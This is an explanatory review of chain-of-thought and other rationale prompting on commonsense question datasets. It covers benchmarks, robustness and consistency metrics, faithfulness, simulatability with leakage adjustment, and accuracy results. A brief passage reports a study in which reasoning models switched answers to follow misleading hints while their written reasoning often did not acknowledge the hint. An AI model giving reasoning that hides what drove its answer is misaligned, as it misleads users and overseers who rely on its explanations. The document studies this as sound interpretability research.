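# Robustness and interpretability of rationale prompting on commonsense questions

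## Commonsense questions and prompts that ask for reasons

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. *Direct prompting* asks the model only for the answer to a question. *Rationale prompting* asks it to write a few sentences of reasons, called a *rationale*, before the answer. The most common form is chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried it on arithmetic, symbol puzzles and questions about everyday life.

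People often claim that rationale prompting makes answers more robust to changes in the question, the prompt or the data, and that it makes them interpretable because the rationale shows why the model answered as it did. Wei and colleagues made early versions of both claims. They called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in the same sentence that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question. They tested robustness by varying the prompt, since prompts can be fragile. In one case they cite, reordering the worked examples moved GPT-3's accuracy between 54.3% and 93.4% on a sentiment task. Three people independently wrote rationales for the same worked examples, and the team also swapped the examples, reordered them and changed their number. Rationale prompting still did better than direct prompting. But these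 checks were mainly on arithmetic word problems and left the test questions unchanged, so they don't show that answers about everyday life would hold up if the question changed.

An invented question makes the difference between the claims easier to see:

> Lena comes home with a wet umbrella. Where should she leave it to dry? (A) wardrobe (B) bathtub (C) bookshelf (D) bed

Suppose a model writes that wet umbrellas drip and bathtubs drain, picks (B), and still picks (B) when Lena is changed to Omar and the umbrella to a raincoat. The model is robust to these changes, but its rationale could still be a poor guide to why it picked (B). Perhaps "wet" and "bathtub" often occur together in the training text, and the model would have picked (B) whatever it wrote beforehand. Now suppose another model writes that umbrellas belong with coats, and picks (A). This rationale may accurately report the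 association that produced the answer. If so, it shows a reader why the model fails, but it doesn't make the model less fragile. The claims of robustness and interpretability would support each other if the model derived its answer from the fact about dripping, since that derivation should survive a change of name or garment. Whether it does so has to be tested, and each claim needs its own evidence.

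### Commonsense questions and the datasets that hold them

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) aims to collect questions that people answer easily without an accompanying document, using what they already know about where things are, what causes what and how people behave. Much of this knowledge is so obvious that people seldom write it down, which is a problem for a system that learns from text. Commonsense answers are also rarely strict truths. *CIKQA* (2022) describes commonsense as "a kind of preference rather than fixed knowledge". For example, Lena could dry her umbrella in the wardrobe with a tray under it, but the question asks for the best of four places. A good rationale therefore has to compare the options, and the wrong options partly determine what the question tests.

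Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets.

| Dataset | Format | Questions | Knowledge tested | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | five options | 12,247 | places, causes, purposes, social conventions | 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA | four options | 5,957 | an elementary science fact plus common knowledge | about 92% |
| QASC | eight options | 9,980 | two school-science facts combined | 93% |
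| StrategyQA | yes or no | 2,780 | general facts joined by unstated steps | 87% |
| HellaSwag | four endings to a passage | 70,000 | what happens next in everyday activities | 95.6% |

The human figures are not quite comparable, because those for CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag give the accuracy of a majority vote of five people, while the OpenBookQA figure estimates how often a single person is right.

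CommonsenseQA is built from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts joined by labelled relations. Crowd workers received one concept, such as "river", and three others that share the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, they wrote a question that only that concept answered, then added two more wrong options. In a sample of 100 questions, Talmor and colleagues found that 41% required spatial knowledge, 23% cause and effect, and 15% social convention, with an average of 1.75 kinds of knowledge per question. When they replaced the carefully chosen wrong options with random concepts, the accuracy of BERT-large, their best model, rose from 55.9% to 92.3%, so scores on this dataset depend heavily on the choice of wrong options.

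Scores also depend on which release of the dataset is used. An early version had three options per question, so guessing scored 33%, compared with 20% on the five-option version. People reached 95.3% on the early version. The reported number of questions also varies between papers. *Beyond Language* (2020), which used the five-option version, reports 12,102.

Researchers have twice added human-written explanations to CommonsenseQA. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected one set, CoS-E, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. One annotator per question saw the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words and wrote a short justification of at least four words. In the three-option version, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer, and Rajani and colleagues say that many remained noisy after quality checks. The explanations' brevity is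 also a limitation. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the explanation is that a frisbee floats on air, which supports "air" but does not address the other options.

*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECQA, a fuller set than CoS-E. For 10,962 questions, annotators wrote separate facts supporting the right option and opposing each wrong one, then turned the facts into a paragraph. On the frisbee question, the facts against the wrong options include that a frisbee ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. The paragraphs average about 50 words, compared with about 7 for CoS-E explanations, and judges who compared the two sets on 100 questions preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases. The judges rated the quality of the explanations. Neither set records how any model arrived at an answer, because the annotators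 started from the correct option and justified it. A model that learns to produce similar text has learned what a good justification looks like, which may or may not reflect how it chooses an answer.

OpenBookQA and QASC are borderline tests of common sense because their questions come from school science. For OpenBookQA, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, gave workers one of 1,326 elementary facts, such as that metal conducts heat, and asked for a question that also needs common knowledge, such as that a steel spoon is metal. However, 21 of the 100 questions the team analysed did not require the science fact. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, set a stricter rule, requiring each question to combine two facts whose link it does not mention. For example, answering what differential heating of air can be harnessed for requires thinking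 of wind, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The StrategyQA question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires a comparison of dates, though nothing in its wording suggests one. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) attached to every question a list of the smaller questions that lead to the answer, along with Wikipedia paragraphs that answer them. They avoided matters of taste, such as whether chocolate is better than vanilla, but accepted answers that are only generally true. For example, the expected answer to whether wood conducts electricity is no, even though damp wood may. Because the questions leave several steps unstated, a written rationale has to supply more of the reasoning than it does for most CommonsenseQA questions.

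In *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a model reads the start of a video caption or how-to article and picks the ending that really followed. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers repeatedly discarded those that a classifier could easily tell from human writing. They did so because an earlier dataset, SWAG, had turned out to contain a *shortcut*, a surface feature that lets a model find the answer without the knowledge being tested. BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, and 74.8% when it saw only the endings.

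### Four ways to put the question

The table shows the umbrella question under each prompting procedure. The model's words are invented.

| Procedure | What the model receives with the question | What it might write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | "The answer is" | (B) | B |
| Zero-shot rationale prompting | "Let's think step by step", then a second prompt asking for the letter | A wet umbrella drips. Clothes, books and bedding would get damp, but a bathtub drains. Then: (B) | B |
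| Few-shot rationale prompting | A few solved questions, each with a rationale and a letter | The umbrella will drip, so it should go where water does no harm. The answer is (B). | B |
| Self-consistency | The few-shot prompt, run five times | Five rationales, ending in B, A, B, D and B | B, by three votes of five |

A *zero-shot* prompt contains no worked examples, and a *few-shot* prompt contains a few. Direct prompting can be either. In the few-shot comparison of Wei and colleagues, both prompts contain example questions with answers, and the rationale prompt adds a hand-written rationale to each. One example asks whether a pear would sink in water. Its rationale gives the density of a pear and explains that the pear would float because it is less dense than water. The model has no other training on the task and imitates the pattern in the prompt. A researcher must therefore write the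 examples, and their wording might also affect the result.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) removes the need to write examples by using one fixed sentence instead. This requires a second call to the model, because the first returns free text that has no fixed ending. The second call includes this text and asks for the final answer.

In all of this work, the rationale comes before the answer, and the order matters. Rajani and colleagues trained a model in both orders. In the version they called reasoning, the model wrote an explanation from the question and the options, and a second model then used the explanation to choose an answer. In the version they called rationalization, the input already included the chosen answer, and the model continued from the word "because". They did not regard these rationalizations as commonsense reasoning. Only an explanation written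 before the answer can have helped produce it, though the order alone does not show that it did.

Self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples several rationales and takes the answer that most of them reach. The researcher lets the model pick less likely words now and then, so that the texts differ. If the *m* samples end in answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns

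$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when a sample ended in option *a* and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition: different sound arguments lead to the same answer, while mistakes scatter. Commonsense datasets strain this a little. On a yes-or-no question mistakes have nowhere to scatter, because every wrong rationale ends in the same wrong word. If the model reaches the right answer in fewer than half of its samples, more votes make the wrong result more certain.

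Voting also complicates interpretability. Three of the five invented rationales end in (B), perhaps for three different reasons, and (B) becomes the final answer because it has the most votes. It isn't obvious which rationale a reader should take as the explanation.

### Reading off the answer

A researcher can score a multiple-choice question without letting the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the researcher can attach each option to the question and see which combination is most probable. Talmor and colleagues did this with one of their baselines. They also tried turning questions into statements first, so that "What is usually next to a door?" with the option "wall" became "Wall is usually next to a door". For the umbrella question, the researcher would compare the probability of a sentence that ends in "bathtub" with that of the same sentence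 ending in "wardrobe", "bookshelf" or "bed". The researcher can also list the options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D.

The researcher can instead let the model write and then extract a letter from the text. Few-shot examples make this easy, since a model that copies their pattern will end with "the answer is" and a letter. Without examples, the researcher uses the second prompt to get the letter. Extraction can fail in ways that comparing option probabilities cannot, because the model may name two options, name none, or argue for the bathtub and then print (A). The researcher needs a rule for such cases, and the rule affects the score.

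Option probabilities also give a finer measure than a single extracted letter. If a change to the question lowers the model's probability for "bathtub" from 90% to 60% without changing its choice, only the probabilities show the drop. When a study scores direct prompting by probabilities and rationale prompting by extraction, part of any difference between them may come from the scoring. One remedy is to let the model write its rationale, append it to the question, and then compare the option probabilities.

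### Structured rationales

The rationales so far are free text, in which the model decides what to mention. A *structured rationale* has a prescribed form. The question lists in StrategyQA are a human-written example. For whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, the steps ask what a penguin's natural habitat is, what conditions make that habitat suitable, and whether Miami has all of them. Each step can refer by number to the result of an earlier one. Applied to Lena's umbrella, the form might be:

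1. What does a wet umbrella do while it dries? It drips.
2. Which of the four places can take the water from step 1? The bathtub.
3. Which letter is that? (B).

Structure makes a rationale easier to inspect. A reader can check step 2 by itself, and an experimenter can replace its answer with "the wardrobe" and see whether the final answer letter changes to match. A structured format can also require facts against every wrong option, as ECQA's does, while free text may not mention the wardrobe. But the numbered steps are still text that the model generates. Step 3 depends on step 2 in that text, but as with free text, it is an open question whether the model's computation has the same dependence.

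### Models that reason without being asked

The early studies compared two prompts on the same model, which wrote reasons only when prompted to. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained *reasoning models*, which write out reasoning before they answer even when not asked to. Much of this training rewards correct final answers. With such a model, there is little contrast between prompts with and without "Let's think step by step", because both produce reasoning.

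Where the developer provides a switch, the useful comparison is then between the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off. With reasoning off, the model answers as it would under direct prompting, but it was trained largely for reasoning, so its direct answers may be worse or better than those of a model without such training. Some models offer only a lower setting, which compares more reasoning with less. Interpretability is also harder to test because some services show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. A test on the summary examines a second piece of writing, which is one step further removed from the process that produced the answer "bathtub".

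## How robustness and interpretability are measured

Researchers call an answer robust when it stays correct after something changes, but they test different changes. Some edit the question or the worked examples, some reword the rationale, and others switch to another dataset. A prompt can be robust to one of these changes but not to another.

Editing the question is the most direct test. If the edit changes the name Lena to Omar, the model should still choose the bathtub. Other edits should change the answer, and Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Position*. Under an *invariance*, f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x the question and g the edit. Under an *equivariance*, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change to the answer that the edit calls for. In a simple case, swapping "wardrobe" and "bathtub" in the list of options moves the correct letter from B to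 A. If the edit instead adds that the bathtub is full of clean laundry, someone has to decide which of the other places is now best.

Some robustness tests change the worked examples in the prompt but not the test question. Wei and colleagues reordered and rewrote their examples. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave the examples rationales that belonged to other questions. Their prompts held six solved questions. On ECQA, rationales from a different dataset lowered the average accuracy of four models by 8.1 points, compared with prompts whose rationales matched their questions and had scored well on a faithfulness test. Swapping rationales between ECQA questions lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when GPT-4o-mini had written them, but did not lower it when people had. These figures measure sensitivity to the worked examples, not to changes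 in the test questions.

Results are harder to interpret when the test questions come from a different dataset. A researcher might train a model on CommonsenseQA, test it on OpenBookQA, and compare its accuracy on the two. But one dataset may be harder than the other, and their questions are not paired, so there is no original answer to compare with each new one.

Finally, the researcher can reword the model's rationale, give it back to the model and ask for the answer again. In *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) call this robustness too. Because the question stays the same, this method tests the link between rationale and answer, so it belongs with the tests of interpretability below.

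### Measures of robustness

Let a test contain *N* questions, each with one altered version. For question *i*, let $y_i$ be the right option and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's choice, and let $y'_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ be the same for the altered version. *Clean accuracy* and *perturbed accuracy* are

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad A' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}'_i = y'_i].$$

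The *absolute accuracy drop* subtracts one from the other, and the *relative accuracy drop* expresses the result as a share of clean accuracy:

$$D = A - A', \qquad R = \frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

*Joint accuracy* counts the pairs in which the model gets both versions right. The *flip rate* counts the pairs in which its choice changes, right or wrong:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}'_i = y'_i], \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}'_i \neq \hat{y}_i].$$

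The flip rate should compare options and not letters, or a reordering of the options would register as a change of mind.

The measure a study reports can determine which prompt looks more robust. In a hypothetical example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with direct prompting and from 90% to 79% with rationale prompting. Direct prompting has the smaller drop in percentage points (10 versus 11), but rationale prompting has the smaller relative drop (12.2% versus 12.5%).

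| Measure | Direct prompting | Rationale prompting | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% | rationales |
| Perturbed accuracy | 70% | 79% | rationales |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 11 points | direct |
| Relative drop | 12.5% | 12.2% | rationales |
| Possible joint accuracy | 50–70% | 69–79% | undecided |

Rationale prompting has higher perturbed accuracy than direct prompting (79% against 70%), so it is the better choice for getting right answers to altered questions. But these figures give little evidence about whether rationales protect a model from the alteration. The absolute drop in accuracy is one point larger with rationales, while the relative drop is a third of a point smaller. Direct prompting looks much better when measured by errors, which rise by half (20% to 30%) but more than double with rationale prompting (10% to 21%). I would not call either prompt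 more robust on these figures, especially since each drop has a standard error of at least about one point with 1,000 pairs.

The drop also doesn't show how many answers switched between right and wrong. It equals the share of questions that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. Direct prompting's 10-point drop could come from 10% of questions going from right to wrong and none going the other way, or from 30% going from right to wrong and 20% going the other way. Joint accuracy would be 70% in the first case and 50% in the second. In general, joint accuracy lies between A + A′ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two accuracies.

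Since joint accuracy tends to rise with accuracy, a comparison of unequal models needs some allowance for this. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, ask how often a model with the same number of right answers would do no better on pairs if those answers fell at random. Suppose a model gets *a* of the 2*n* questions in *n* pairs right, and both questions right in *c* of the pairs. The probability of exactly *c* complete pairs is

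$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, the pairs with one right answer, and which of the two answers is right in each of those pairs. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* right answers. A model's *relative consistency* is the sum of the probabilities for every value up to its own *c*. In their example with 100 pairs, one model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly and completes 45 pairs, while another answers 150 and completes 55. Random placement would give the first about 42 pairs and the second about 56, so their relative consistency is 93.0% and 37.1%, even though the second has more right answers and more complete pairs. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. Two versions of one question are usually about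 equally hard, so a high score may partly reflect the questions.

The number of altered versions also matters. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote seven for each question and averaged joint accuracy over pairs of the original and one altered version. Random guessing among four options gets both questions in a pair right about 6% of the time, but the paper lists a guessing level of 0.0015%, which is the chance of getting all eight versions right. This makes the models' scores look further above chance than they are.

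A model that samples its words may flip its answer between runs even when the question hasn't been edited. If it picks the bathtub 90% of the time and the wardrobe otherwise, two runs on the original question disagree 18% of the time. A flip rate of 20% after an edit would then be weak evidence that the edit had an effect. Running the original question twice gives a baseline flip rate to report alongside the rate after the edit.

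### The comparison that a robustness claim needs

The claim that rationales make answers more robust compares two drops, which takes four measurements. The invented figures fill the cells as follows.

| | Clean questions | Perturbed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Rationale prompting | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Gain from rationales | 10 points | 9 points | |

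The bottom row shows that rationales add 10 points on the original questions and 9 on the altered ones, so almost all of the advantage on altered questions was already present on the originals. If a study tested only altered questions, it would find the 9-point gain, which might be misread as robustness. Testing only rationale prompting would show an 11-point drop, but not whether direct prompting would have dropped more.

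The conditions being compared must differ only in the rationale. They need the same model, questions and number of worked examples, since examples help even without rationales. In the experiments of Dhaini and colleagues, six examples without rationales raised average accuracy on ECQA from 76.0% to 79.1%. If a study compared a rationale prompt that has examples with a direct prompt that has none, the measured effect of the rationales would include this gain.

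Scoring also has to match across prompts. In HellaSwag-Pro, direct prompts are zero-shot and, for open models, scored by option probabilities, whereas rationale prompts produce text and some include three examples. A drop measured within one row of its results is still meaningful, but these differences make it hard to attribute a gap between rows to the rationales.

The same four cells work for a change of dataset or a reordering of worked examples, but not for a change to the rationales, because a direct prompt has no rationales to reword or exchange. In that case, the natural comparison is with direct prompting on the same examples, which shows whether a prompt with damaged rationales performs worse than one without rationales.

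### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's prediction. The rationale about dripping umbrellas is plausible whether or not it is faithful, and so is the text that a model learns to write from human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the program's actual reasons.

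Their definitions imply two rules for testing. People should not rate faithfulness, because someone who could see how the model decided would not need the explanation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) repeats this doubt about human raters. The test should also ignore whether the answer is right, because an explanation can accurately report the causes of a wrong answer. The rationale about coats could be faithful even though "wardrobe" is the wrong answer.

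An explanation can be useful without being even partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct an example in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though those words played no part in any answer.

What a test of faithfulness should look for is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on one or more of these assumptions:

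- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse the assumptions, and each is easier to use to challenge an explanation than to support it. If a model picks the bathtub for Lena's umbrella because bathtubs drain, and for Omar's because bathrooms are warm, the second assumption makes its rationales suspect. Consistent rationales would prove little, however, since a model could give the same false explanation every time. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that a determined tester will always find a case where an explanation fails, because any explanation is a simplification. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input,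 rather than whether it is faithful.

Published figures for faithfulness depend heavily on the test. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a reasoning model changed its answer to match a misleading hint. The questions came from academic examinations, not commonsense datasets. A search for set phrases found that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases. The same search backed by a panel of language models found this in 82.6%, and a separate language model acting as judge in 69.7%. The gap was largest for hints that stated someone's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the panel method found an acknowledgement and the judge did not, while the reverse happened twice. According to Young, the phrase search detects whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while the judge assesses whether the answer depends on it.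 Model rankings also changed with the method, and Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under one and seventh under another.

Dhaini and colleagues similarly found that two automatic tests, which labelled rationales as faithful or unfaithful, disagreed on about half of them. This was partly because one test counted only the top-scoring quarter as faithful, while the other had no such quota. Continuous scores can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports checking several measures on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful. All the measures separated the models, but one ranked them in the wrong order. A reported faithfulness rate should therefore name the test used, and rates from different tests should not be compared.

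### Simulatability, and rationales that give the answer away

*Simulatability* is a more practical measure. It tests whether the rationale helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the model's answer. The observer's prediction is compared with the model's own answer, right or wrong, so simulatability follows the rule about correct answers.

A rationale can be scored by how often an observer who sees it and the question predicts the model's answer, but this score can be too high for two reasons. On an easy question, the observer would have guessed the answer without the rationale. If the rationale states the answer, as in "so she should use the bathtub", the observer only has to read it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses these two problems in turn.

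For question *i*, let $s_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the question *x* and the rationale *e* together, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i(x)$ and $s_i(e)$ be the same for the question alone and the rationale alone. Subtracting what the observer could do without the rationale leaves its effect:

$$\delta_i = s_i(x,e) - s_i(x).$$

The effect is 1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. To handle the other problem, Hase and colleagues sort the rationales by $s_i(e)$. If the observer can name the answer from the rationale without seeing the question, the rationale *leaks* the answer. They average the effect within each group and then take the plain mean of the two averages:

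$$\mathrm{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,s_i(e)=0}\delta_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,s_i(e)=1}\delta_i\right),$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking rationales.

The score gives equal weight to the mean for leaking rationales and the mean for non-leaking ones, because the leaking group would dominate an average over all rationales. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak. If leaking rationales improved prediction by 2 points and the others by 20, the average over all rationales would be 4.7 points, while the equally weighted mean would be 11. Discarding the leaking rationales would also remove their influence, but Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often names its conclusion. The drawback of equal weighting is that a small group of non-leaking rationales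 determines half of the score, so sampling noise in that group has a large effect on the result.

Adjusting for leakage makes a large difference on CommonsenseQA. One of the tested models gave its answer and then explained it. The observer, a small language model called T5 that had been trained on the task, predicted 92.3% of that model's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. The leakage-adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people, because the model's explanations had mostly revealed its answers.

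It is less certain whether such a score tracks what people would do. Three of the researchers took the place of T5, the observer model, for 600 data points. Their results agreed fairly well with T5's on leakage (a rank correlation of 0.53), but much less on the effect of individual explanations (0.29). The researchers' results often showed no effect where T5's showed that an explanation had helped or harmed. Crowd workers' ratings did not follow the adjusted scores at all closely. On CommonsenseQA, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, which suggests that people find an explanation more convincing when it states its conclusion.

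Simulatability also doesn't prove faithfulness. A rationale written after the fact can help an observer as long as it fits the model's habits. Hase and colleagues tested a system that wrote a rationale for every option before choosing one, and it scored 10.3. Another system wrote one rationale from the question before answering, and it scored 3.8. The higher score shows that an observer learned more from the first system's rationales, but not what determined its choice.

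### Tests that pull in opposite directions

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its rationale by editing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. A paraphrase should not change the answer, but an inserted mistake should if the answer follows from the rationale. Yeo and colleagues score both tests by flip rate, which is how often the answer changes. They count a low rate as good after a paraphrase and a high rate as good after a mistake.

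Three invented models show why one of these tests is not enough.

| Model | Flips after a paraphrase | Flips after a mistake | Paraphrase test | Mistake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its rationale | 0% | 0% | perfect | fails |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 100% | 100% | fails | perfect |
| Follows what the rationale states | 0% | 100% | perfect | perfect |

The model that ignores its rationale gets a perfect paraphrase score because changing the rationale cannot affect its answer. This score is not evidence of interpretability, and a study that reported only the paraphrase test would rank this model level with the one in the bottom row, which follows its text. Averaging the paraphrase and mistake tests does not solve the problem. If *p* is the flip rate after paraphrases and *m* the rate after mistakes, the average of 1 − *p* and *m* is 0.5 for both faulty models. Neither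 can tell a paraphrase from a mistake, yet a score of 0.5 could be misread as moderate quality. The difference *m* − *p* is clearer, since it is 0 for both faulty models and 1 for the model that follows its text.

A model may change its answer after a mistake is inserted into its rationale without choosing the option that the mistake supports. For example, it might switch to the bed after the inserted sentence claims that the wardrobe has a drain. A stricter test, one of several that Dhaini and colleagues used, rewrites the rationale to support a particular option and counts only switches to that option. Even this test shows only that the rationale influences the answer. The model might also rely on something missing from the rationale.

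An answer that doesn't flip is also ambiguous evidence, because the model may still be able to recover it from the rest of the rationale or from the question. In a factual question answering example from *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), an edit moved a record company's headquarters from Santa Monica to New York City, but the answer was still recoverable. In the umbrella example, replacing "bathtubs drain" with "bathtubs are blue" leaves a model plenty of reason to choose the bathtub. *RFEval* (2026), a set of tests with flawed reasoning, tries to prevent this by instructing the model that writes the flawed text to put a critical error early, build on it, and avoid "recoverable" errors. The instructions also forbid stating the final yes or no, because the model being tested could copy that answer and appear to follow the reasoning.

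### Faulty edits and questions with several good answers

All of these measures assume that the researcher knows what the right answer is after an edit. If an edit changes the right answer and the researcher keeps the old one, the scores reward the wrong behaviour. Let *v* be the share of such edits, *p* the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and *q* how often it gives the outdated answer on the faulty ones. Measured perturbed accuracy is then

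$$A'_{\text{measured}} = (1-v)\,p + v\,q.$$

With 10% faulty edits, a model that reads every question perfectly has *q* = 0 and loses 10 points, while a model that ignores the edits and repeats its original answers loses none. This could bias a comparison between prompts. If writing a rationale makes a model more sensitive to the altered wording, faulty edits will increase the drop more under rationale prompting than under direct prompting. In the invented example, a small number of faulty edits would account for the extra point.

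Edits meant to change the answer carry a different risk, because the new answer has to be clearly best. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) uses a language model to add two to four sentences to CommonsenseQA questions. Its instructions ask for a realistic addition that unambiguously supports exactly one option, different from the original answer. A language model may not meet this requirement. Li and colleagues found that some machine-written variants had several correct options or impossible contexts, and they kept 11,200 of 24,260 after human checks.

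The answer key may be doubtful even before any editing. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) sampled 125 questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, which asks about social situations. Five people rated each option for plausibility on a five-point scale, without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions from each dataset, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. One Social IQa question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for it. The raters gave 4.8 to "proud", which is not the official answer, 4.2 to "relieved" and 3.6 to "accomplished".

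The researchers found that the most common faults in the suspect questions were ambiguity and options that did not fit the wording. Most of the unsuspicious questions had no prominent fault. Accuracy was also lower on the suspect questions. On CommonsenseQA, people agreed with the official answer on 92.6% of the unsuspicious questions and 70.4% of the suspect ones, while GPT-4 agreed on 92.0% and 59.3%.

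When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of cases, so it would be too strong to say that a fifth of the answer key is wrong. Rating options in isolation is also a different task from the one the questions set, and five ratings per option leave room for chance. But a question with a defensible key can still have a second good answer, which is enough to distort the measures. A model that gives "proud" and "relieved" nearly equal probability may switch between them after a harmless change of name, which lowers its measured robustness, or after a slight mistake in its rationale, which raises its measured faithfulness.

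Researchers can check the edits by having people answer both versions of each question. If people's accuracy falls as far as the model's, the edits are probably at fault. Where people split between two options, researchers can report results with and without those questions. This takes extra work because new edits need new human answers, but it's hard to see how else to tell whether a one-point difference between prompts is real or comes from a handful of bad questions.

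## Accuracy with and without rationales, and with the wrong ones

Asking for a rationale usually changes accuracy on unaltered commonsense questions by a few points at most, and it lowers accuracy almost as often as it raises it. Early results were somewhat better. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that rationale prompting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, from about 78% to 80% on CommonsenseQA and from about 69% to 78% on StrategyQA. Later work with newer models finds a smaller gain on StrategyQA and a small loss on CommonsenseQA.

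### The gain from asking for a rationale

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared rationale prompting with direct prompting on the same model and dataset. Where a paper tried several prompts of either kind, they kept the best of each. Rationales added an average of 14.2 points in symbol manipulation, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other kinds of task, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Those tasks include translation, text classification and many others besides commonsense questions, so the 0.7-point gain is not an estimate for common sense.

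Their own experiments give one. They tested 14 models on 20 datasets, five of which they class as commonsense. They used zero-shot prompts of both kinds and took each model's most likely output. The table shows the average of the scores they list for the 14 models.

| Dataset | Direct prompting | Rationale prompting | Change (points) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.9% | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |
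| StrategyQA | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 | 11 of 14 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 68.2% | 66.9% | −1.3 | 4 of 14 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 86.4% | 86.4% | about 0 | 8 of 14 |
| WinoGrande (which of two things a sentence refers to) | 71.8% | 74.1% | +2.3 | 10 of 14 |

The average over all five datasets rises from 74.8% to 75.7%. The increase comes entirely from StrategyQA, since the other four together show no change.

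Sprague and colleagues tested which gains from rationales were larger than chance would produce, using 14 models on 13 datasets of commonsense, knowledge and less formal reasoning. Because this makes 182 comparisons, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.00027 for each. The gain was significant in 59 comparisons, 26 of them on two collections of examination questions, where rationales mainly helped with the mathematics. StrategyQA showed a consistent gain in ten models. A threshold this strict will miss some small but real gains, and the test looked only for improvements, so it can't show whether any losses were significant.

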